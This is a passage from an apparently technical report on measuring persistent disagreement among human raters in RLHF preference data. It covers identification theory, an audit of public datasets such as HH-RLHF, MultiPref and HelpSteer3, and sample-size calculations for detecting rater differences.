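The correction was tested in a simulation with 40 possible prompts and responses arranged in a circle and three equally common types of rater. Two types had favorite responses 20 steps apart, and the third type's favorite was in the middle. The average score was highest near the two outer favorites, but standard training favored the middle. Corrected training favored the outer ones, and increasing the correction beyond its theoretical strength brought the result even closer to the best policy. The simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the test doesn't show how well the correction works on people.

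A real dataset may also contain no repeats. J then has to use pairs of different comparisons to predict how a rater would label the same comparison twice, and it will miss stable opinions that don't carry over from one comparison to another. A modest number of real repeats would show whether J's predictions are right.

### An "equal or cannot say" option

Repeated labels can't show how many raters have no preference. If the interface forces those raters to choose and they toss a coin each time, their labels look exactly like those of raters whose preferences waver. In the example with τ = 0.16 and an even split, α, the share of true responses that are "no preference", could be anything from 0 to 0.84.

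The remedy is an extra button. If raters press it whenever they have no preference, the share of presses is α. But one label per rater with this option leaves τ as uncertain as before, apart from a lower ceiling. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both additions to determine all three quantities:

| Data collected | Average preference μ | Persistent disagreement τ | No preference α |
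|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous forced choices | Known | Upper limit only | Upper limit only |
| Forced choices with repeats | Known | Known | Upper limit only |
| One label with the extra option | Known | Upper limit only | Known |
| Repeats and the extra option | Known | Known | Known |

One simulation tested rules for deciding when to average out noise, personalize or ask for more information. A rule using repeats identified when to personalize but not when to ask, and a rule using the extra option did the reverse. Only a rule using both kinds of data reliably chose all three actions.

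The extra option also protects the estimate of τ. Suppose that 40% of raters have no preference and always click the response on the left, while the other 60% choose each side equally often. On a forced choice, the two groups' leans are 1 and 0, so the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Repeats would show substantial persistent disagreement even though the raters' preferences don't differ.

A single button still doesn't distinguish "these are equally good" from "I can't compare these", so Saravanan and colleagues also analyze an interface with a separate button for each. Repeating comparisons that offer the option also shows whether the same people keep declining to choose, and whether they lean one way when they do choose. All of this assumes that raters use the button honestly, because someone who presses it to save effort will inflate α.

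### Recovering the types

τ does not determine how opinions are distributed among raters. If 20% of raters choose A with probability 0.9 and 80% choose it with probability 0.4, the labels split evenly and τ is 0.16. The same is true if half the raters choose A with probability 0.7 and half with probability 0.3. Pairs of repeated labels have the same distribution in both populations, so no number of pairs can show whether the group that favors A is half the population or a fifth.

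A third label from each rater distinguishes the population with equal types from the lopsided one, which two labels cannot do. With equal types, 18.5% of raters choose A all three times and 18.5% choose B all three times. In the lopsided population, 19.7% always choose A and 17.3% always choose B. These differences are small, so recovering the types takes far more raters than detecting that they exist.

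With *T* types, one comparison has *T* choice probabilities and *T* − 1 population shares to estimate, which makes 2*T* − 1 unknowns. A rater who labels the comparison *m* times chooses A between 0 and *m* times, and the frequencies of those counts supply *m* equations. So *m* must be at least 2*T* − 1, and the statisticians Teicher and Blischke showed in the 1960s that this is also enough. Each rater must therefore give three labels for two types, five for three types and seven for four. Few raters would judge the same two responses seven times, and those who did would remember their earlier answers.

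A third label from each rater can also show which response has the higher average score. In the earlier population with gaps of 1.5 and 3.72 points, A has the higher average, but anonymous labels can't show it. Pairs can't either, because swapping the names of the responses leaves μ and τ unchanged. With three labels each, 37.6% of raters choose A every time and 32.8% choose B every time, and swapping the names reverses those figures. Inferring scores from these frequencies still depends on the Bradley–Terry formula.

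Labels on different comparisons can replace the repeats if raters of the same type share the same probabilities. With two types, three comparisons are enough as long as the types differ on all of them. Write c₁₂ for the covariance between labels on comparisons 1 and 2, and so on. Then

τ₁ = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

If c₁₂ is 0.16 and the other two covariances are 0.08, persistent disagreement is 0.16 on the first comparison and, by the same method, 0.04 on the third. These estimates don't require any rater to label the same comparison twice. The joint frequencies of the three labels then give the size of each type.

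Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) extended this to more types, using Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables. They divide each rater's labels into three sets, or views, that are independent given the rater's type and that each distinguish the types well enough. For binary labels, three comparisons are enough for two types, five for up to four types and seven for up to eight, apart from rare exceptions. But many raters must label the same comparisons, so the method doesn't work on a dataset in which everyone sees different prompts without further assumptions. It also misses stable opinions specific to one comparison, which could be detected by having raters label the same comparison more than once.

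### Are binary choices insufficient?

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) appear to contradict much of this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity: The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*. They conclude in the abstract that binary comparisons can't identify hidden preferences, even with infinitely many users.

The theorem is narrower, because it assumes that a response's score is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that each rater has a personal set of weights, β. The goal is to learn how β is distributed in the population. The negative result holds even with infinitely many raters if each gives only *one* binary label. The proof uses two equally common types of rater with opposite weights, β and −β, whose anonymous labels always split evenly.

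A rater identifier is useless when each rater gives only one label, because there is nothing to link. Opposite types of rater who choose a given response with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 cannot be detected from single labels, but two labels from the same rater have a covariance of 0.16. The covariance identity and the impossibility result are therefore compatible, because they concern different numbers of labels per rater.

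Chidambaram and colleagues prove that many binary labels from the same rater can determine that rater's β, if the comparisons are varied enough. They object that the number of labels needed grows with the number of features, which could be enormous for a realistic reward model. This is a fair objection to learning each rater's weights, but learning how weights are distributed across raters is easier. Under the conditions they set for ternary choices, two linked binary labels per rater should be enough to determine the distribution. With a single feature, one label per rater determines the averages of β, β³ and the other odd powers, which are all zero when half the raters have weight β and half have −β. Linked pairs also determine the averages of the even powers, starting with β², and the odd and even averages together determine the distribution.

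One choice of a favorite among three responses can be enough to identify how raters' weights are distributed. This follows from a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and colleagues, which requires features that vary freely, weights that are independent of the responses shown, and a distribution whose tails aren't too heavy. A rater who picks A from three responses has preferred A to both B and C, so the single choice already links two comparisons by the same rater. But the theorem depends heavily on the formula for how people choose. Without it, a population in which everyone picks at random among three responses produces the same data as one split equally between people who always pick A, always B and always C. Single choices among three responses therefore can't replace repeated labels from the same rater when the question is whether raters waver or differ from one another.

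The accompanying experiment used simulated raters, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each rater made one choice between phrases. Ternary choices raised the trained models' accuracy on the opposite personalities from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both, while accuracy on the third fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the raters' personalities known reached 71% to 77%. The improvement was in the predicted direction, but one ternary choice per person was clearly not enough to recover the personalities well.

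The difference between one label per rater and several is easy to miss. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), restates the result without the condition of one label per rater and says that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. A developer who believed this might redesign the interface when recording a rater identifier and collecting a few labels from each rater would have been enough. The word "ternary" also causes confusion, because *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses it for labels on two responses that allow a tie.

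### Are repeats independent?

The covariance identity assumes that a rater's two labels are independent given the rater. Without that assumption, and if leans stay constant, it becomes

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = τ + the average covariance within raters

The pairs alone are not enough to separate the two terms. Remembered answers make the second term positive, and passing moods can too. Suppose all raters are alike, and each picks the long response with probability 0.7 on some days and 0.3 on others, equally often. Two labels given on the same day disagree 42% of the time, so τ = 0.16. If the second label is given on an unrelated day, the two disagree 50% of the time and τ = 0. "Persistent" therefore only means lasting at least as long as the interval between the labels.

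Longer intervals between labels give raters' tastes more time to change. If they do change, the covariance captures only the disagreement between raters that persisted, so it underestimates how much they disagreed when they gave their first labels.

The premise can also fail in a way that shows up in the data. Some raters may take a second request as a hint that their first answer was wrong, and switch. If enough do, raters disagree with themselves more than with each other, and the estimated τ is negative. Since τ is a variance, its true value can't be negative, so a clearly negative estimate is evidence that something is wrong. An estimate that is too high can't be spotted this way. The simulations by Saravanan and colleagues don't test the premise, because they assume it.

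Different raters must also be independent of each other. If they discuss the comparisons, they disagree less often, and the gap between the two rates shrinks even though their private opinions haven't changed.

### Links other than the rater

The derivation works for any recorded grouping, not just grouping by rater, if labels within a group are independent given that group. Suppose that half the raters read instructions that lead them to choose the long response with probability 0.7, and the other half read a version that makes it 0.3. Two different raters who read the same version disagree 42% of the time, while two drawn at random disagree 50% of the time. Doubling the gap gives a variance between versions of 0.16, and the calculation requires no rater identifiers or repeats.

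The choice of baseline matters when there are only a few groups. Two raters disagree 58% of the time if they read different versions and 42% if they read the same one. Subtracting 42% from 58% and doubling the result gives 0.32, twice the true value. The correct baseline is the disagreement rate when each label's version is drawn independently, so that half the pairs share a version. With thousands of raters, the choice hardly matters because two random labels almost never come from the same person.

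Recording the session as well as the rater helps separate lasting tastes from moods. Suppose two labels for the same comparison disagree 50% of the time when they come from different raters, 44% when they come from the same rater in different sessions, and 42% when they come from the same rater in one session. If labels are coded as ±1, lasting differences between raters account for a variance of 0.12, and effects that persist only within a session, including raters' memory of their first answer, account for another 0.04.

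Linking each label to both its rater and its instruction version can also help explain why raters differ. Saravanan and colleagues note that τ includes any stable influence on a rater's labels, such as how the rater reads the task, and not just the rater's values. If each rater reads only one version of the instructions, τ is the variance between versions plus the average variance between raters within a version. In the example with two versions, repeated labels from the same raters would give τ = 0.16, which might suggest a population with two kinds of taste. Recording the version as well would show that all of this variance came from the instructions.

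## What public preference datasets record

Estimating persistent disagreement requires rater identifiers, several raters on the same comparison, and repeat judgments by the same rater. No major public preference dataset was designed to provide all three. HH-RLHF, one of the most widely used, provides none. OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, which are two years older, include rater identifiers and some comparisons judged by more than one rater.

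### The main datasets compared

Four tests are possible, depending on what a dataset records:

- **Ceiling.** Overlap alone gives an upper limit on persistent disagreement, equal to twice the rate at which different raters disagree.
- **Feature test.** With identifiers and several labels per rater, an analyst can code each choice by a feature such as length, then check whether raters' averages differ by more than chance.
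- **Controlled feature test.** With identifiers and overlap, the analyst can first subtract what other raters chose on the same comparison. This allows a fair comparison of raters who saw different material.
- **Direct estimate.** With repeats and overlap, the analyst can calculate τ itself.

| Dataset and size | Rater identifier | Raters per comparison | Comparisons per rater | Repeats | Random assignment | Test permitted |
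|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarisation, 179,000 labels | Yes | Mostly 1, plus a shared pool | About 2,400 (mean) | None known | Unclear | Feature test; controlled on the shared pool |
| WebGPT, 19,578 | No | 1 | Hidden | None known | Unclear | None |
| HH-RLHF, 169,352 | No | 1 | About 1,470 (mean) | None known | No, raters write prompts | At best a feature test within conversations |
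| Stanford SHP, 385,000 | No | Many, merged into vote totals | Hidden | No | No, readers choose what to vote on | None |
| OpenAssistant, ranked replies | Only for message authors | Several, merged | Hidden | None known | Unclear | None |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, about 83,000 | No | One merged label | Hidden | None known | Unclear | None |
| HelpSteer2, 12,000 | No | 3–5 | Hidden | None known | Unclear | Ceiling |
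| HelpSteer3, 40,476 | No | 3–5, of which 3 kept | About 19 kept (mean) | None known | No, partly by expertise | Ceiling, biased by filtering |
| Chatbot Arena (2023), 33,000 | Yes | 1 | About 2.5 (mean) | None planned | No, users write prompts | Very weak feature test |
| MultiPref, 10,461 | Yes | 4 | About 184 (mean) | None known | Unclear | Controlled feature test |
| PRISM, 27,172 | Yes | 1 | 19 (median) | A few, by accident | No, raters write prompts | Feature test |
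| DICES, 350 and 990 conversations | Yes | 123, and 60–70 | All 350 in the smaller set | None known | Not needed in the smaller set | Controlled feature test, on safety ratings |
| Community Alignment, 233,319 | Yes | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | 67 (median) | None known | Unclear | Controlled feature test |

The counts for HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026), which presents Community Alignment. The counts for MultiPref come from *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025). The means are total labels divided by the number of raters, so a few very active raters can pull them far above the number of labels a typical rater gave.

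Raters contributed unequally to HH-RLHF. Zhang, Milli and colleagues count 115 raters, an average of 1,470 comparisons each. But Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data when they chose which raters to keep working with. If that share held for the whole release, those 20 averaged about 6,800 comparisons each and the other 95 about 360.

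OpenAI's summarisation comparisons are better suited to these tests than most later datasets. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) counts 92,900 training examples from 53 raters and 86,100 test examples from 63, with 40 raters in both. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. An analyst could look for these shared questions in the released data by finding comparisons with the same post and both summaries. Raters averaged 2,400 labels each, so there would be 240 to 480 shared questions per rater. Raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, so average persistent disagreement can be at most 0.56.

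Shashidhar and colleagues used the identifiers to look for groups among 21 of the raters. They learned a list of eight numbers for each rater and reported how similar the lists were. The strongest similarities were 0.80 and −0.88. But 21 raters form 210 pairs, and about two of those pairs would reach 0.8 or −0.8 if the lists were random. Splitting the raters into two groups raised the reward model's accuracy from 52.1% to 53.2% for one group and 52.7% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. The data may well contain rater types, but this analysis is very weak evidence for them.

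Several datasets in the table record something other than one person's choice between two responses. Stanford SHP infers preferences from Reddit users' votes on comments, so *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) has its AI judge predict which answer readers are more likely to upvote. DICES records whether raters found a conversation safe. Its smaller set is unusually complete. All 123 raters judged all 350 conversations, so an analyst can calculate the covariance between the ratings of any two conversations.

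Some popular datasets have no human raters. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 labelled both UltraFeedback and Nectar, while Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference mix human and AI labels. Asking GPT-4 the same question twice would measure how much GPT-4 varies, not how much people differ from each other.

PluriHarms (2026) contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found seven pairs of similarly worded prompts in it. They obtained 673 of a possible 700 observations from 100 raters, so nearly everyone had rated both prompts in each pair. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) records preferences about how AI agents handle private information. Its interface includes an "Unsure/Flag for Review" option, which is similar to the "cannot say" button that measures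 α, but raters might also use it to report a faulty question.

### Was Community Alignment the first with overlap?

Several preference datasets had more than one rater judge the same prompt before Community Alignment did. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI had 5% of the questions answered by five different raters each. MultiPref has four raters on every comparison and HelpSteer2 has three to five, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues had already analyzed both in *Diverging Preferences* (2025). Zhang, Milli and colleagues call Community Alignment the first such dataset, setting DICES aside because it covers only safety, but the claim is wrong as stated.

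Community Alignment stands out for the depth of its overlap, with at least ten identified raters, drawn from a pool spanning five countries, on each of 2,582 prompts. In their conclusion, Zhang, Milli and colleagues make the narrower claim that it is the first open dataset to combine overlap with written explanations. Even this is doubtful, since the three to five raters on each HelpSteer3 comparison also had to justify their choices in a sentence or two.

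Community Alignment's ten raters per prompt give a much better picture of how opinion divides on a prompt than MultiPref's four. But Community Alignment has 3,603 raters, and if its overlapping labels were spread evenly with ten per prompt, only about one pair of raters in 56 would share a prompt. In MultiPref, an even spread would give each pair 2.4 comparisons in common, which makes it better for checking whether the same two people keep disagreeing.

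The word "comparison" also means something different in Community Alignment, where raters choose a favorite from four responses. The median rater had 26 conversations and made 67 choices, or between two and three per conversation.

### No rater identifiers

A missing column of rater identifiers is the most damaging defect in the table, because without identifiers the labels can never show that raters differ. It is also the easiest defect for a dataset's owner to repair if the original records survive. Anthropic must once have known who labelled what in HH-RLHF, because Bai and colleagues picked out the most prolific workers by name or account. Replacing each account with a random code would be enough for a feature test, although releasing identifiers safely takes some care.

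HelpSteer3 would gain even more from adding rater identifiers. Wang and colleagues report over 6,400 raters, and the release retains about 121,000 of their labels, or about 19 per rater. PRISM has about as many labels per rater, but HelpSteer3 has four times as many raters and three raters on every comparison.

Outsiders can sometimes work out which labels came from the same rater. In HH-RLHF, the rater chooses a response at every turn, and a typical conversation contains about four comparisons. When the release includes several comparisons from one conversation, they begin with the same text, which shows that one rater made them. But those labels also share a topic and a session. A rater who picks the longer response three times in a conversation about tax law might pick the shorter one when asking for a recipe.

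Dataset owners can also remove voter identifiers. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, included a pseudonym for each voter in its 2023 release but omitted the pseudonyms from a later release of about 55,000 votes, prepared for a public competition.

### One label per comparison

If only one person labels each comparison, we can't measure how often people disagree about it. A rater who picks the shorter response may have unusual taste, or the longer response may have been bad. HH-RLHF, PRISM and most of OpenAI's summarisation data have this problem. *Constitutional AI* (2022), which reuses the HH-RLHF data, also describes a single crowdworker labelling each pair.

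Anyone can add labels to HH-RLHF later, because the release contains the prompt and both responses. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) did this for 720 comparisons in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They recruited 33 people through a graduate computer science course and had two of them judge each comparison. The two gave the same answer 59% of the time, counting "no preference" as a third answer.

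The same people also scored each response separately, at a different time. When Dsouza and Kovatchev turned those scores into preferences, they matched the same rater's direct choices only 60% of the time, about as often as raters agreed with each other. Changing the task format lowers self-agreement, so the similar rates don't show that the raters hardly differed. A fair baseline would compare one person's direct choices with another person's scores.

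New labels also come from different annotators. Labels from computer science students in 2025 can measure how much those students differ from each other, but not how much Anthropic's crowdworkers differed in 2022. Only Anthropic could try to recontact those workers, and their preferences may have changed since.

Repeat ratings by the same person are even scarcer than overlap between raters. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used datasets lack them because people rarely rate the same output again. PRISM has a few by accident, since raters sometimes typed the same greeting more than once and got the same reply. One rater scored an identical "Hello" exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

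These accidental repeats can't replace planned ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which a PRISM rater had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). The median rater's rate was 56%, so raters with many such pairs must have been more consistent than those with few. The pooled figure therefore mostly reflects a few raters. Of the 136 cases, 44 involved identical text, and many of those were greetings, which leave hardly any room for differences in values.

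### Few comparisons per rater

For a rater who chooses long and short responses about equally often, the estimated share of long responses has a standard error of about 11 percentage points after 19 choices, 6 after 67, and 4 after 184. It is about 32 points after 2.5 votes, the average for a Chatbot Arena user. Pooling many raters can partly compensate for this imprecision when testing whether raters differ, but not when sorting individual raters into types.

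The counts also overstate how much is known about each rater. PRISM raters made a median of 19 comparisons, but in a median of only six conversations. After the first turn of a conversation, raters stay on the same topic and choose between samples from a single model, the one whose response they preferred in that turn. If choices in the same conversation had a correlation of 0.3, 19 of them would provide about as much information as 12 independent ones.

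A dataset's owner can fix this only by going back to the same people, which requires contact details as well as identifiers. That is realistic for a company with a stable workforce but nearly impossible for Chatbot Arena, whose voters are passing visitors.

### Prompts written by the raters

Raters write their own prompts in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Chatbot Arena. This makes the data more realistic, but it can make raters with the same tastes look different. Suppose half the raters ask for code, where anyone would pick the longer response with probability 0.7, and the other half ask quick factual questions, where that probability is 0.3. Two labels from the same rater then have a covariance of 0.16, the same as if there were two opposed types with δ = 0.4. A feature test would falsely indicate a difference in taste when the raters had only asked different questions.

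The analyst can adjust only for topics that someone has coded. Random assignment removes the problem without any coding, because it gives every rater the same mix of comparisons on average.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers review each other's conversations and judge the same pairs of responses, but self-written prompts also made these overlapping judgments less useful. Agreement depended on the subject, and people who often discussed difficult topics got lower agreement scores. The models also changed frequently during the project, which made comparisons harder. Bai and colleagues concluded that these scores were a poor guide to the quality of a conversation.

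Those reviews are still second labels, and Anthropic could publish them if it kept them. It could also randomly assign the stored conversations to new raters. Neither step would recreate the original situation, because the person who asked a question knows what they wanted from the answer. Nobody can now find out how the original raters would have judged prompts they never saw.

Community Alignment avoids part of this problem. Its raters began some conversations with shared, pre-written prompts and others with their own, so an analyst can restrict the test to the shared prompts.

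### Merged and filtered labels

Majority voting hides how evenly raters split, and it makes any identifiers useless, because the merged label doesn't belong to a rater.

Merging raters' labels by majority vote also makes preferences look stronger. If each of five raters picks A with probability 0.6, the majority picks A 68% of the time; with probability 0.8, the figure is 94%. In both cases, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the merged labels would give a gap between the scores roughly twice as large as one fitted to the individual labels.

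Some developers also remove labels that disagree with the others. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed most on each comparison, then dropped the comparison if those three were more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3. They explain that in such cases the task was probably too subjective or raters had missed something important.

Keeping only the three closest ratings can create agreement where none exists. If five raters choose between two options by tossing coins, at least three must match, so the three kept ratings are always unanimous. With four raters this happens 62.5% of the time, and with three, 25%. The effect is less extreme in HelpSteer3 because its scale is finer. The published weighted kappa for HelpSteer3 is 0.89 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to filtering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues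 measured only 0.39 in HelpSteer2's unfiltered labels, which came from a somewhat different task.

Dataset owners can fully repair this defect if they kept the individual labels. The HelpSteer2 and MultiPref teams worked with Zhang, Wang and colleagues to release individual labels that had previously been public only in merged form. For HelpSteer2, this restored about 2,000 comparisons that the original release of 10,000 had left out because annotators disagreed too much. SHP is harder to repair because Stanford never had the individual votes, which belong to Reddit.

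In the restored labels, raters clearly diverged on 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of these disagreements and attributed 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2 at least partly to response length. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not error.

That conclusion is plausible but not established, because people who waver about length would also tend to split over a long and a short response. MultiPref's rater identifiers allow a better test of whether the raters who chose the longer response on one comparison keep doing so on others.

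The HH-RLHF interface recorded how strongly raters preferred one response over the other, and the instructions told them to use the middle buttons when two responses were equally good or bad. Bai and colleagues left out every comparison with the weakest level of preference, so the released data can't be used to measure how often raters had almost no preference. Anthropic could restore those records if it still has them.

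### Why developers collected data this way

Most of these datasets were built to train reward models, and for that purpose labeling a new comparison seemed more valuable than labeling an old one again. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that taking the most common answer of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison "to maximize label throughput".

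Reward models also tolerate bad labels well, which reduces the incentive to check them. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets at random. The reward models kept 79% to 95% of their accuracy, depending on the dataset and the model.

But the same research suggests that collecting repeats would reduce accuracy only slightly. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the summarisation data improved accuracy by only 1.1%. In their own experiments, PKU-SafeRLHF produced the largest average gains, at 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling. Spending a tenth of the labels on repeats would leave 10% fewer new comparisons, which is about 0.15 of a doubling. At these rates, accuracy would fall by between 0.2% and 0.7%, even if the repeats added nothing to training.

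Developers also treated disagreement as a sign of poor work. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which describes how the PKU-SafeRLHF data was collected, reports that the research team checked at least 10% of each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. If they checked 50 labels from a careful rater whose tastes matched theirs 80% of the time, the batch would have only about a 5% chance of passing. The team warned that aiming for complete agreement could introduce the researchers' own biases.

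Other projects had similar rules. *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset from the same group, used 70 full-time raters and reports that splitting the task into two stages raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. For *Cheems* (2025), a Chinese dataset, 29 professional raters discussed their differences until they reached a consensus based on the guidelines "rather than personal judgment". Seeking agreement makes sense for questions with a correct answer, such as whether a piece of code runs, but on matters of taste it removes the differences that a test for hidden context is meant to detect.

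OpenAI found that filtering its summarisation data generally made reward models less accurate. Labels that raters were unsure about were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the raters who agreed least with others didn't help.

For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, Bai and colleagues didn't filter crowdworkers by agreement, and they let them interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit. They expected a large, varied dataset to be about as cost-effective as a smaller one with more checking. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time. HH-RLHF may therefore contain many real differences between raters, but the release lacks the columns needed to find them.

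The documented privacy decisions concern demographics, though privacy could also explain the missing identifiers. Anthropic and OpenAI both surveyed their raters anonymously, and Bai and colleagues explain that they collected no identifying information with the answers. Protecting raters doesn't require leaving out identifiers, since OpenAI published them with its summarisation labels, and PRISM, MultiPref and Community Alignment include them too. Anthropic could still add pseudonyms to HH-RLHF, but if its survey was truly anonymous, it could never match a rater's labels to their age, education or politics.

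## How many repeated labels detection needs

A few hundred pairs of repeated labels are enough to detect strongly opposed tastes, but the number needed rises quickly as the differences between raters get smaller.

### Counting matching pairs

Suppose that 241 raters each label the same evenly split comparison twice. If every rater tosses a coin for each label, the two labels match half the time, so the number of matching pairs behaves like the number of heads in 241 tosses. If half the raters choose A with probability 0.7 and half with probability 0.3, the labels match 58% of the time. Concluding that raters differ when at least 134 pairs match gives a false-positive rate just under 5% and about 79% power. The test is one-sided because persistent differences between raters can only make matches more likely.

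On a lopsided comparison, labels match often even when raters are identical. If everyone chooses A with probability 0.8, two labels match 68% of the time. The intraclass correlation ρ allows for this by dividing persistent disagreement by the total variance of the labels:

ρ = τ / (1 − μ²)

On an evenly split comparison, the total variance is 1, so ρ equals τ, which is 0.16 for the two types above. On an 80–20 comparison, the total variance is 0.64, so the same τ gives ρ = 0.25.

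The number of raters needed for any ρ follows in six steps:

1. Subtract the average label μ from every label and divide by the standard deviation, √(1 − μ²). The labels now have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Multiply every two labels that one rater gave to the comparison. By the covariance identity, these products average ρ. A rater with *m* labels supplies *m*(*m* − 1)/2 products, so *R* raters supply *Rm*(*m* − 1)/2.
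3. Work out how far the average product strays by chance. If raters don't differ, each product has mean 0 and variance 1, and the products are uncorrelated, even those that share a label. Averaging divides the variance by the number of products, which leaves 2/[*Rm*(*m* − 1)]. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation.
4. Set the threshold at 1.645 standard errors above zero. A normally distributed average exceeds that level by chance 5% of the time.
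5. For 80% power, the true ρ must lie another 0.842 standard errors above the threshold, because a normal average falls further than that below its true value 20% of the time. So ρ must equal 2.487 standard errors.
6. Solve for *R*:

R ≈ 12.4 / [m(m − 1)ρ²]

| ρ | Equal, opposed types with this ρ | Raters with 2 labels each | 3 labels each | 4 labels each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 72% and 28% | 155 | 52 | 26 |
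| 0.16 | 70% and 30% | 241 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 66% and 34% | 618 | 206 | 103 |
| 0.05 | 61% and 39% | 2,470 | 824 | 412 |
| 0.01 | 55% and 45% | 61,800 | 20,600 | 10,300 |

Halving ρ quadruples the number of raters. For two opposed types ρ is δ², so halving the type effect multiplies the number by 16.

A third label from each rater cuts the number of raters needed by two thirds and the total number of labels by half, because three labels form three pairs instead of one. This assumes the third answer is as independent as the second, which is doubtful if raters remember their earlier choices.

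### Checks against published calculations

Medical researchers plan studies of measurement reliability with the same kind of test. *Sample size requirements for reliability studies* (Donner and Eliasziw, 1987) gives exact power curves for it, and the later *Sample size and optimal designs for reliability studies* (Walter, Eliasziw and Donner) gives a formula that closely approximates such exact results. *A simplified guide to determination of sample size requirements* (Bujang and Baharum, 2017) tabulates sample sizes from that formula. For ρ = 0.2, it lists 152 subjects with two measurements each and about 61 with three, whereas the simple formula gives 155 and 52.

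With three labels per rater, the simple formula underestimates the number of raters needed because it ignores the extra variation when raters differ. For two opposed types and an even split, the test amounts to counting raters who give the same answer three times. That happens 25% of the time when raters answer at random and 40% of the time when ρ is 0.2, and distinguishing these rates takes about 56 raters. The published sizes are for numerical measurements, so they needn't match exactly. A developer collecting three or more labels per rater should add 10–20% to the figures for small samples in the table, and more when the formula gives only a few dozen raters.

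Another check comes from *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), in which crowd workers rated 200 conversations about films, with at least five raters for each. Müller and colleagues calculated that this design would detect an intraclass correlation of about 0.06 with 80% power. The conversations take the place of raters here because the question was whether conversations differ consistently. With *R* = 200 and *m* = 5, the simple formula gives 0.056, and the formula from Walter and colleagues gives 0.060.

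That study's results were odd, though. Its basic model estimated a correlation of 0.00 for 17 of 18 qualities, such as accuracy and rapport, while a model that also allowed for strict and lenient raters estimated 0.12 to 0.30. With randomly assigned conversations, the two estimates should be close, because both include differences in strictness in the total variance. Müller and colleagues attribute the zeros to those differences, but a fitting problem is more likely, since 200 conversations were plenty to detect a correlation of 0.12.

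Walter and colleagues also find that when ρ is about 0.4 or higher, two or three measurements per subject minimize the total number of measurements. When ρ is lower, more repetition is better. At ρ = 0.1, by their formula, a study needs about 1,230 labels in total if each rater gives two, but only about 210 if each gives twenty. Raters would not judge the same two responses twenty times in good faith, so a developer has to get the extra labels from other comparisons.

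Detecting a correlation takes much less data than measuring it precisely. With 241 pairs and a true ρ of 0.16, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.12, so the developer would learn that raters differ but have little idea by how much. Reducing the margin to ±0.05 takes about 1,500 pairs. In *Issues of Cost and Efficiency in the Design of Reliability Studies*, Shoukri, Asyali and Walter address how to choose the numbers of subjects and repeats that give the most precise estimate.

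A developer may also want to show that ρ exceeds a value other than zero, for instance because remembered answers alone could produce a correlation of 0.1. Cantor gives a formula for this in terms of kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that equals ρ for repeated labels. If ρ is really 0.2, showing that it is above zero takes about 152 pairs, while showing that it is above 0.1 takes about 606.

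### Pooling pairs over comparisons

The pairs can come from more than one comparison. If 62 raters each repeat ten comparisons, they supply 620 pairs, enough to detect an average ρ of 0.1. This takes 1,240 labels, nearly the same number as when 618 raters repeat a single comparison, but a tenth as many raters.

The analyst has to subtract each comparison's own average label. Suppose identical raters choose A 80% of the time on half the comparisons and 20% of the time on the other half. Repeated labels match 68% of the time, but the overall average is an even split, which implies a 50% match rate. Subtracting the overall average would therefore give a false ρ of 0.36.

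If only a few raters see each comparison, its average label is uncertain. Using pairs of different raters as the baseline removes the resulting bias but adds noise. With *k* raters per comparison and two labels from each, the number of pairs needed rises by a factor of 1 + 1/[2(*k* − 1)], which is 50% more pairs with two raters, 25% with three and 6% with ten.

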